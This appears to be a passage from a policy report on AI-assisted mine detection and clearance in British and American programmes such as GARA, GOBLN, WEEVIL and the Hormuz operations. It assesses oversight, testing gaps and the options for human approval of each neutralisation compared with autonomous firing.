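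For GARA, the shortage of specialists could matter most when the project is handed over to its operators. The ministry expects more AI systems to move from researchers to the organisations that will operate them. Dstl's scientists know how they trained the detector and where it performs poorly. If the Army takes over the project without enough specialists, it may be able to operate the equipment but not judge a supplier's test results or spot a bad update.

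The ministry also reports that its suppliers vary in ability, that contract terms are inconsistent, and that parts of the organisation may lack the experience to be good customers. These are frank admissions for an official publication, but the publication doesn't say how many systems the ministry has assessed, delayed or stopped, or how many specialists it lacks. It shows that the ministry has built an organisation for checking AI, but not how well the checks work.

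Faster procurement will add to the pressure. CSIS describes a three-month fast-track procurement process that began in April 2026, and argues that recent reforms have sped up buying without necessarily addressing how AI differs from other purchases. Three months is very short for testing a detector in several seasons and on several kinds of ground, unless most of the test evidence already exists.

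### Criticism of British oversight

*Britain's military AI revolution* (Overton, 2026), which the charity Action on Armed Violence published on 26 October 2026, makes a broader criticism. It argues that Britain is adopting military AI faster while secrecy, dependence on private contractors and weak safeguards raise doubts about human control. Cole and Wilkinson (2026) had called for stronger limits earlier that month in *The United Kingdom's Military AI Ambitions Need Guardrails*, after the new government reaffirmed its ambitions for AI.

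The complaint about secrecy has some basis in GARA's case, because its accuracy figures and safety case are not public. There is good reason to withhold some of this, since an enemy could exploit knowing which mines the detector misses. But the ministry could publish how many targets and what kinds of ground the tests covered, and whether independent testers took part, while revealing little that would help an enemy.

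Pollard (2025) had already told Parliament in *Defence*, a written answer from October 2025, that AI from outside suppliers must meet the same standard under JSP 936 as the ministry's own. The rule is sound, but enforcing it takes skilled staff, and the ministry says it does not have enough. No official reply to Overton appears to be public as of early December 2026.

The charge that the safeguards are weak is harder to judge. JSP 936 contains many compulsory requirements, and a team that followed them all would test a mine detector thoroughly. However, projects can adapt requirements they cannot meet, and outsiders cannot see how often this happens.

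Two recent changes may make outside scrutiny harder. Drone Wars, a group that campaigns against armed drones, reports in *Will UK learn the dreadful lessons of the Minab school bombing* that the ministry has replaced its AI ethics panel with an "AI Expert Advisory Group". It also reports that ministers have given a new £100 million taskforce for rapid AI development "exemptions from standard financial and procedural controls". It is unclear whether those exemptions affect any checks in JSP 936, and there is no public sign that GARA is one of the taskforce's projects.

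## How do other systems divide the decision, and could the machine act alone?

Britain and the United States are testing or using at least four kinds of equipment that find mines with AI or clear them from a distance. No public evidence shows that AI in any of them decides by itself to destroy a mine. In British naval mine hunting, sailors identify and neutralise the mines. The British Army's remote-controlled plough clears a lane without anyone identifying what is in it. GOBLN, an American system that finds mines with a drone and fires mortar rounds at them, is the least clear case because the US Army has not published who approves each shot.

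Letting a machine fire alone makes the most sense during a breach under fire, when the enemy may be jamming the radio. Even then, a person can usually approve the lane or the targets before the attack begins.

The public record has many gaps:

| System | What the AI does | Who identifies | Who authorises neutralisation | Public information on testing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK-French naval mine hunting | Filters sonar data and picks out likely mines | Sailors in a remote command centre | Sailors, but at what level is unknown | Navy evaluation planned after delivery in 2025; results unknown |
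| US Navy mine hunting, including Hormuz in 2026 | Recognises mines in data from underwater drones; use in Hormuz unconfirmed | Unknown | Unknown, though divers could place charges | No accuracy figures |
| Ground-based Multi-Mission Payload | Detects, classifies and reports hazards | The AI gives the first label; who confirms it is unknown | Unknown | Prototype shown in April 2026; no accuracy figures |
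| GOBLN | Recognises mines in images from a drone | Unknown | Unknown | Live firing at mines in March 2024; success rate unknown |
| WEEVIL and Project ATILLA | None described so far; autonomous operation planned | Nobody | One operator drives the plough; who approves the lane is unknown | Prototype tested on a surrogate minefield; results unknown |
| Ukrainian underwater disposal vehicle | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown |

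### Mine hunting at sea

Britain and France jointly bought the Maritime Mine Counter Measures (MMCM) system. An uncrewed boat tows a sonar while operators in a portable centre, on a ship or ashore, detect and neutralise mines from miles away (DE&S, *Autonomous Mine-Hunting Systems*). *UK receives first MMCM primary system under MHC Block 1* (Scott) reports that Britain has accepted the first of four systems. When the boat, Ariadne, arrived in March 2025, the Royal Navy (2025) said it would let sailors identify and neutralise mines in safer conditions.

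The word "autonomous" can mislead. The programme's director, quoted by DE&S, called Ariadne a "Degree 3 autonomous vessel". On the International Maritime Organization's scale, degree three means that a vessel has no crew aboard and people control it remotely.

AI is used once the sonar data arrives. The Royal Navy (2025) announced a £10 million contract in December 2025 for new command centres, whose software will use automatic target recognition to filter and refine the raw data. The maker, Thales, says the software processes sonar data up to four times faster (Seapower, *Thales Delivers the World's 1st Autonomous Mine Hunting System*). Neither the company nor the navy has said how many mines it misses. Sailors can decide only about objects that get through the filter, so they won't know about a mine that the software filters out, just as people using a drone survey map won't know about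 a mine that it does not mark.

British sailors were due to train on Ariadne with Thales and then evaluate it independently. No results appear to be public.

The navy can also clear mines without identifying them first. Its SWEEP system uses uncrewed boats to send out magnetic, electric and acoustic signals that set off mines. DE&S describes it as a complement to mine hunting, for mines that sailors cannot deal with in other ways. A person chooses the area to sweep, and any mine there that responds to the signals explodes.

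The largest recent test of naval mine clearance was in the Strait of Hormuz, which Iran said it had mined after the US-Israeli war against it began in February 2026. Stephen N R's *How US used Navy divers, underwater drones to clear Strait of Hormuz* relays a Financial Times account of the four-month American operation. Uncrewed boats and underwater vehicles searched the seabed with sonar, mostly at night. A diver could then swim to a suspected mine and attach a charge, or a robotic craft could destroy it. A diver who attaches a charge has at least been beside the object, but the account does not cover who approved the detonations or what part AI played.

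The International Maritime Organization estimated that there were about 80 mines in key shipping lanes. If the teams found and destroyed all of them, they averaged about two every three days. A person could easily have approved each detonation at that pace. The teams probably spent most of their time searching and checking suspicious objects, so letting the machines fire without approval would have saved very little time.

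The US Navy is trying to speed up recognition instead. *US Navy turns to AI firm Domino* (Stone, 2026) describes a contract worth up to $99.7 million for Project AMMO, which trains underwater drones to recognise mines from sonar and camera images. The software also tracks how well each model performs in the field. Domino, the contractor, says it has cut the time needed to train the drones to recognise a new mine from as much as six months to days. That would be valuable in a strait full of unfamiliar mines, but Domino gave no detection rates, and such fast retraining leaves little time to check whether a model can still recognise the mines it learned earlier.

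Britain sent its own mine hunters to the region with a remotely operated underwater vehicle called Defender, according to *Royal Navy Deploys New Mine-Hunting Drone as 15-Nation Hormuz Coalition Takes Shape* (Schuler, 2026). Defender finds a mine, shows it to the operator on video and attaches a charge, which the team detonates from a safe distance. The specialist makes the decision, as with a bomb disposal robot on land. Lieutenant Commander James Carpenter, who commands one of the navy's diving squadrons, called the use of remote means "whenever possible" a fundamental principle of EOD.

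*UK Minehunting Force Arrives in Middle East* (Schuler, 2026) reports that the force reached the Middle East later in June. It was preparing for a mission that depended on an agreement between the United States and Iran, so its arrival is not evidence of how well the equipment works on real mines.

According to Schuler, Ukrainian forces are also already using Defender. There is little other public evidence on Ukrainian practice, and no official Ukrainian source appears to explain who identifies the mines or who gives the order to destroy them.

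### A detector that only reports

The US Army's Ground-based Multi-Mission Payload is the closest American counterpart to GARA's mine detector, although it works from the ground. *Army researchers modernize breaching for ground platforms through AI-enabled explosive hazard detection* (Lafontaine, 2026) describes a prototype that the Army showed at Fort Belvoir, Virginia, in April 2026. Its developers have fitted the sensors and software to a military vehicle, a robot dog and an eight-wheeled robot. An AI model detects and classifies explosive hazards and marks them on a digital map that crews and the command post share.

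As described, the AI's job ends with reporting the hazard. The Army has not said who checks a label before it appears on the map, or who then decides what to do about the hazard. A shared map spreads mistakes, such as a wrong label or a missing hazard, as quickly as correct warnings.

The Army says the payload replaces hours of manual scanning with an automatic process that takes milliseconds, freeing soldiers to watch the wider battlefield. If they do stop scanning, nobody will be looking for the mines the software fails to mark, and automation bias does the most harm when mines go unmarked.

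Sergeants attached to the research centre try out the equipment, and engineers sometimes change it the same day. This is a good way to fix an awkward screen, but the only adviser Lafontaine quotes is a communications specialist, so his comments are better evidence about usability than about mine detection. The developers plan more work in other climates and list snow, sand, dust and foliage among the conditions the system must handle, but they have published no detection rate for any of these conditions.

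The design also lets the Army add algorithms from any source at any time. One of the three carriers, the eight-wheeled robot, has instruments for what Lafontaine calls "multiple threat removal". If the Army puts the detector and a disposal munition on the same robot, it will have to decide whether to connect them.

### GOBLN: a drone, a mortar and a missing decision

The Ground Obstacle Breaching Lane Neutralizer (GOBLN) has three parts, according to Henderson (2024) in *Landmine detection and neutralization*: a small drone that finds the mines, a mortar on a vehicle, and the munition the mortar fires. People often call the whole system a drone. The Army wants the system to open a lane wide enough for vehicles while its soldiers stay out of the minefield.

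According to *Remote Breaching*, a set of US Army slides (Burke, 2024), GOBLN is meant to work from about a kilometre away, clear a lane up to 150 metres deep with one load of ammunition, and have a 90% chance of completing its mission. At 150 metres per load, a Russian minefield 500 metres deep would take four loads.

The slides also call for a fire control station that works either manually or remotely from about 1.6 kilometres. This suggests that an operator has some part in firing, but that part could be examining each mine, approving a list, or simply switching the system on. One concept has onboard cameras "confirm target", which could mean that either a person or software checks the image.

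Armstrong's *US Army Next Generation Breaching Technology* calls the drone's software both "aided" and "automated" target recognition. "Aided" usually means that the software helps a person decide, while "automated" can mean that the software decides. The test mortar aims itself and has an automatic loader for 20 rounds. If the drone's coordinates go straight to such a mortar, the order to fire may be the only step left for a person, and a programmer could remove that step without changing the hardware.

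According to Army Recognition's *US Army Deploys GOBLN Drone for Military Mine Clearance Operations*, the drone can also operate semi-autonomously without GPS or communications. This doesn't show that the mortar can fire without an order.

The best-documented test took place at Yuma, Arizona, in March 2024. The team laid out six lanes of American and Soviet-designed anti-tank mines, filled with explosive but fitted with inert fuzes. Over three weeks it fired more than 200 mortar rounds at them (Henderson also says more than 250) and inspected the damage after each sequence. In the best outcome, the mine burned out without exploding. The Army has not published how often this happened or how many mines remained dangerous.

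That test measured what the rounds did to mines whose positions the team already knew. An earlier event, in April 2023, had linked the drone's recognition software to a mortar's fire control system. *Fort Walker hosts collaborative anti-mine, robotic breaching exercise* (Hall, 2024) describes a larger exercise at Fort Walker, Virginia, in June 2024 that ran through the whole sequence. A drone found mines, simulated mortar fire followed, and a crew drove through the gap. Developers played the soldiers, so the exercise was not a user trial.

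By mid-2024 the GOBLN team had run 16 tests of its own and watched more than 30 demonstrations by companies and other services, according to Fite and Makhijani (2024), who worked on the programme. At one demonstration, an Italian company tested its ground-penetrating radar on a minefield it had set up itself. Fite and Makhijani thought the technology needed more work even under these favourable conditions.

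*Autonomous Breaching System will surpass legacy systems to enhance breaching operations* (Richardson, January 2026) describes a system that joins AI detection to neutralisation. The article includes a picture of the GOBLN drone but does not explain how the two projects are related or who would authorise each shot. Burke's schedule had GOBLN entering full development in fiscal year 2027, so the Army still has time to write a rule on who authorises each shot into the requirements.

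### WEEVIL clears the lane, whatever is in it

WEEVIL, the British Army's remote-controlled mine plough, is built on a Warrior infantry fighting vehicle and has cameras so that one person can operate it from a distance, according to the Ministry of Defence's *New British Army robotic mine plough aims to better shield soldiers*. TROJAN, by contrast, takes a crew of three into the minefield. WEEVIL pushes mines aside instead of destroying them, so live mines may remain along the edges of the lane it clears.

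Dstl and the manufacturer tested the prototype on a surrogate minefield in Newcastle. The ministry said the test was successful and that WEEVIL was faster and safer than current equipment, but it did not publish WEEVIL's speed or how many mines it left in the lane.

The Army's project to bring WEEVIL into service is spelled both ATILLA and ATTILA in official papers. The Ministry of Defence's *Project ATILLA* (2025) is a procurement notice for up to six breaching vehicles that can run with or without a crew, at an estimated £12 million before VAT. A second phase, alongside the first, would "move from remote to autonomous operation". The notice gave January 2026 as the contract's start date, but in December 2025 Pollard told Parliament that the project was still in its concept phase, that the Army had adapted one Warrior, and that he expected the equipment in service in 2032 (Parallel Parliament,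 *Bomb Disposal*, 2025).

GARA keeps its AI separate from both platform control and disposal munitions, which makes sense for a drone that only surveys the ground. That separation is impossible for a plough, because an AI that drives it also neutralises every mine the blade moves. GARA's rule doesn't apply to ATILLA, but both are mine-clearing projects, and the ministry is planning autonomy for ATILLA that it has ruled out for GARA.

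This need not be a contradiction. If an engineer drew a lane on a map and the software only kept the plough in that lane, a person would have decided which ground to clear. But if the software could change the route to avoid a ditch or a wrecked tank, it would be making part of that decision. The notice does not specify which kind of autonomy the Army wants.

American soldiers have already tested the first kind. *XVIII Airborne Corps Tests Emerging Autonomous Attritable Systems for Today's Battlefield* (Allums, 2026) reports that they drew digital routes and sent autonomous trucks to open a breach at Fort Bragg in August 2026. Some of the equipment used explosive line charges. Allums writes that a gun protecting the trucks from drones had a "human-authorized effector", meaning that a person had to approve its fire, but does not say whether a person also had to approve firing the line charges.

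In July 2026, the US Army chose four companies to develop autonomous machines that can breach minefields while the enemy is watching and shooting (John, 2026, *U.S. Army selects four contractors for Engineer Autonomous Breaching Capability*). A unit is due to assess the machines in early 2027.

### Reasons to let the machine act alone

Under American doctrine, planners should expect 50% casualties in a deliberate breach. Armstrong cites US Army modelling of attacks on complex obstacles in which every breach failed. Planners who face such losses will take seriously a machine that could go instead of soldiers.

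But most of that benefit comes from taking soldiers out of the vehicle, which remote control also does. In the opinion piece *How autonomous tech can make combat engineering safer*, US Army captain Hamilton (2025) calls for remote-controlled or autonomous breaching vehicles because crewed ones are such valuable targets. To justify letting the machine fire on its own, an army needs a reason why a person at a safe distance cannot make the decision to fire.

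The most obvious reason to let the machine act alone is that it may lose its radio link. If a robot must wait for approval, a jammer can stop it, possibly in the middle of the lane it is clearing and with a column of vehicles behind it.

In June 2026, engineers of the Oregon Army National Guard used a drone to place an explosive charge on a wire obstacle. Clyne (2026), in *Soldiers test drone-delivered breach capability*, reports that the engineers detonated the charge through a physical line instead of by radio, so that an enemy could neither jam the signal nor set off the charge early. First Lieutenant Andrew Lucas, one of the project's leaders, thought the next step could be a drone that recognises the wire and places the charge without outside control, so there would be no signal to jam.

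The test shows that soldiers can keep the firing decision when they do not trust the radio, which is a more modest conclusion than Lucas's. A physical line limits the distance and could snag or break, so it would not suit every breach. But a vehicle could also drive a planned route without a radio link, stop, and wait for a firing order, so losing the link is a much better reason to automate movement than to automate firing.

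Another argument is that large numbers of mines could overwhelm the operators. *Successful Large-Scale Combat Operations Require Artificially Intelligent Breaching Munitions* (Carvelli, 2026) proposes sending swarms of small explosive robots to blow up mines that AI has found. These munitions do not exist yet. Carvelli, a US Army engineer officer, would have the commander plan the lanes and soldiers "validate and redirect the process as necessary". He thinks people could later move from in the loop to on the loop if efforts to make the AI respect ethical limits succeed.

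The number of decisions depends on the task. A survey of a whole district may produce thousands of marks, but a breach needs decisions only about the mines in the lane. Suppose a drone marks 40 objects there. At 15 seconds each, one person could look at all of them in ten minutes, or two people in five. Buried mines don't move, so people could do most of this work before the attack, unless the enemy is still adding mines by rocket or drone after the assault has started.

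Those 15 seconds would not be enough to work out a munition's condition, but a breach seldom requires that. If the engineers plan to destroy the object from a distance, they mainly need to know that it is probably a mine and that nobody is near it.

The strongest argument for letting the machine act alone is that armies and navies already use ploughs, line charges and SWEEP to clear mines without identifying them. If this is acceptable, it seems odd to insist that a person examine each object before a more precise machine may destroy it. Precision also saves ammunition. An Army researcher quoted by Richardson points out that a system able to hit a single mine would not need a whole line charge.

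The systems differ in how much ground a person must judge acceptable for an explosion. In August 2024 the US Army fired a line charge from an uncrewed carrier. According to Defense One's *Tomorrow's soldiers may breach minefields with robots made from decades-old APCs* (2024), the charge was as long as a football field and cleared a lane eight yards wide, an area of about 670 square metres. An engineer can look over such a strip, decide that an explosion anywhere in it is acceptable, and fire once. A machine that searches for mines over 40 hectares could fire anywhere in an area about 600 times as large, and nobody knows in advance where.

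A person using a line charge chooses a strip of ground as the target and does not need to identify each mine in it. Because the person still chooses the target, the use of line charges is not evidence that a machine can safely choose its own.

### What could go wrong

The risk to civilians is the most serious concern outside a battle. Without a team leader to watch the cordon, a machine needs software that detects people as well as software that detects mines, and a failure of either could kill people. Training could make this worse. In Carvelli's example, an AI trained on photographs of mines with people next to them might learn to destroy mines only when people are nearby. A careful test would probably catch a fault this obvious, but might miss a weaker tendency of the same kind.

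At sea, the people at risk include the navy's own personnel. In Hormuz, divers and robotic craft took part in the same operation. A craft that fired without human approval would have needed the position of every diver, which is hard to get because underwater communication is poor.

The harm from firing at objects mistaken for mines depends on where they are. In the earlier survey example, a detector marked about 110 places, and fewer than ten of them held mines. A machine that fired at every mark would waste about 100 charges and blow about 100 holes in farmland, some of them perhaps near a pipe or a fuel tank. In a dense minefield at the front, most marks would be correct, and firing at the wrong ones would usually waste only ammunition. The argument for autonomous firing is therefore stronger for breaching a minefield than for clearing land, for the same reason that line charges are acceptable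 in a breach.

An enemy could also exploit the machine's predictable behaviour. Cheap decoys would use up its ammunition, and a decoy beside a bridge that friendly forces needed could cause the machine to damage the bridge. A person might also be fooled, but could question why the enemy had left a single mine there.

Booby traps can strengthen or weaken the case for letting a machine act alone, depending on its design. Armstrong counts more than 2,500 types of mine and warns that booby traps and improvised devices make the problem worse. A robot that drives up to a mine or touches it may set off a second device. A mortar that fires from a kilometre away avoids that danger to its crew, and sending a technician closer just to involve a human would make little sense. But somebody still has to judge whether the mine was destroyed. A mine with a damaged fuze may be more unpredictable, and software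 that records it as destroyed would send the next vehicle over it.

An autonomous system can destroy only the mines it finds, so the engineers must still proof the lane.

Escalation is mainly a naval problem. On 30 August 2026, American forces struck Iranian launchers that were preparing to fire mines into Hormuz, according to the US military. The next day, Iran's Revolutionary Guards claimed that a supertanker had hit two mines on a route that Iran had not authorised. Maritime authorities had reported no confirmed mine strikes during the conflict. If an uncrewed American craft mistook an Iranian underwater sensor for a mine and destroyed it in these conditions, Iran could treat this as a deliberate attack, and the United States would have to explain an action that none of its personnel had approved.

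A human operator could make the same mistake, and two countries already exchanging missiles might not change their plans over one sensor. No autonomous mine hunter is publicly known to have caused an escalation. The danger is probably greater in a tense peace, when each side is looking for signs that the other has started a war. A person can hold fire for a political reason that is not in the sonar data, such as talks due to begin the next morning.

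Rushing mine clearance at sea also gains little once the fighting ends. Vianello and Giorguli argue in *Why Modern Navies Still Need a Mine Countermeasures Force* that destroying the mines is not enough, because shipowners and insurers must also believe that the route is safe. A record of what each object was and which person identified it would probably reassure them more than a machine's count of its own detonations.

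### Approving a batch, an area or nothing at all

An army has several options between requiring a person to approve every shot and requiring no approval at all. Read strictly, GARA's rule requires trained people to decide both what each object is and whether to neutralise it, and the AI must have no control over the vehicle or the munition.

| Arrangement | Does it meet the strict rule? |
|---|---|
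| A person approves each shot | Yes |
| A person examines every object in a batch, then approves them together | Yes, if ordinary software carries out the list and the approval expires |
| A person approves the AI's list without examining each object | No |
| A person approves an area for a set time, and the AI chooses the targets | No |
| A person chooses a lane, and a remote plough or line charge clears all of it | Partly: a person decides on neutralisation, but nobody identifies the mines |
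| The AI chooses and fires unless a supervisor vetoes it | No |

Batch approval is the most promising way to save time. A technician might study images of twelve suspected mines, reject two, and approve the other ten together. A robot or mortar would then neutralise them one after another. Because the technician judged each object separately, the machine is carrying out ten human decisions. A technician who only glances at the list and presses "approve all" has made just one decision, which is to trust the software.

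The main weakness is that somebody may walk into the danger area after the technician has approved the list. Each approval therefore needs an expiry time, and a person should confirm that the area is clear before each shot. That check can take seconds because the technician has already identified the mine.

The machine must also fire at the object that the technician approved. A mortar fires at coordinates, so an error of a few metres could make the round hit the wrong place. A robot could compare its camera picture with the approved image, but if AI makes that comparison, its output helps to trigger the munition, and the AI is no longer separate from the firing. The simplest solution is to send the new picture to a person to check. If the link is too poor to send it, the robot should leave the object alone.

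GOBLN could work this way. The drone would survey the lane, an engineer would examine the marks, and the mortar would receive only the positions the engineer had approved. Nothing public shows that the Army has chosen or rejected this design.

**Area approval**, a form of prior control, lets the machine destroy any mine it finds inside a boundary before a deadline. The machine would keep working through jamming and could cope with mines that arrive during the attack. Area approval may satisfy the general British policy, but it fails GARA's strict rule because the AI identifies each mine and triggers the munition. The requirement for separation would exclude it even on the looser reading of that rule.

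If an army uses area approval, it should apply the line charge test and approve only ground where it would accept an explosion at any point. A fenced strip of enemy minefield under constant observation might pass, but a village would fail however accurate the detector. A short time limit on the approval helps because the area is less likely to change before it expires, and a cap on the number of shots would limit the damage if the software started firing at stones.

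**Supervision with a veto** gives the person surprisingly little control. Suppose one operator watches six machines, each of which finds an object every minute and waits ten seconds before it fires. The operator has ten seconds for each decision, without a pause until the operation ends. Experience with people who read sonar and X-ray images gives no reason to expect that an operator would catch most errors in those conditions.

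A veto is also less safe than an approval requirement if the link to the operator breaks. A machine that needs approval waits, while one that fires unless vetoed goes ahead when nobody can see what it is doing. An engineer could program the second machine to stop whenever it loses contact, but jamming would then stop it as easily as one that needs approval, which removes the main reason for using a veto.

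In planned clearance, a delay of a few minutes rarely matters, so it is fairly easy to require that a person approve objects singly or in properly examined batches. In a breach, however, if the enemy scatters new mines across the lane during the assault and jams the radio, a machine that follows GARA's rule will stop, and soldiers behind it may die. The older solution is to keep a plough or a line charge ready, so that an engineer can order the whole lane cleared again without relying on software to identify what is in it.
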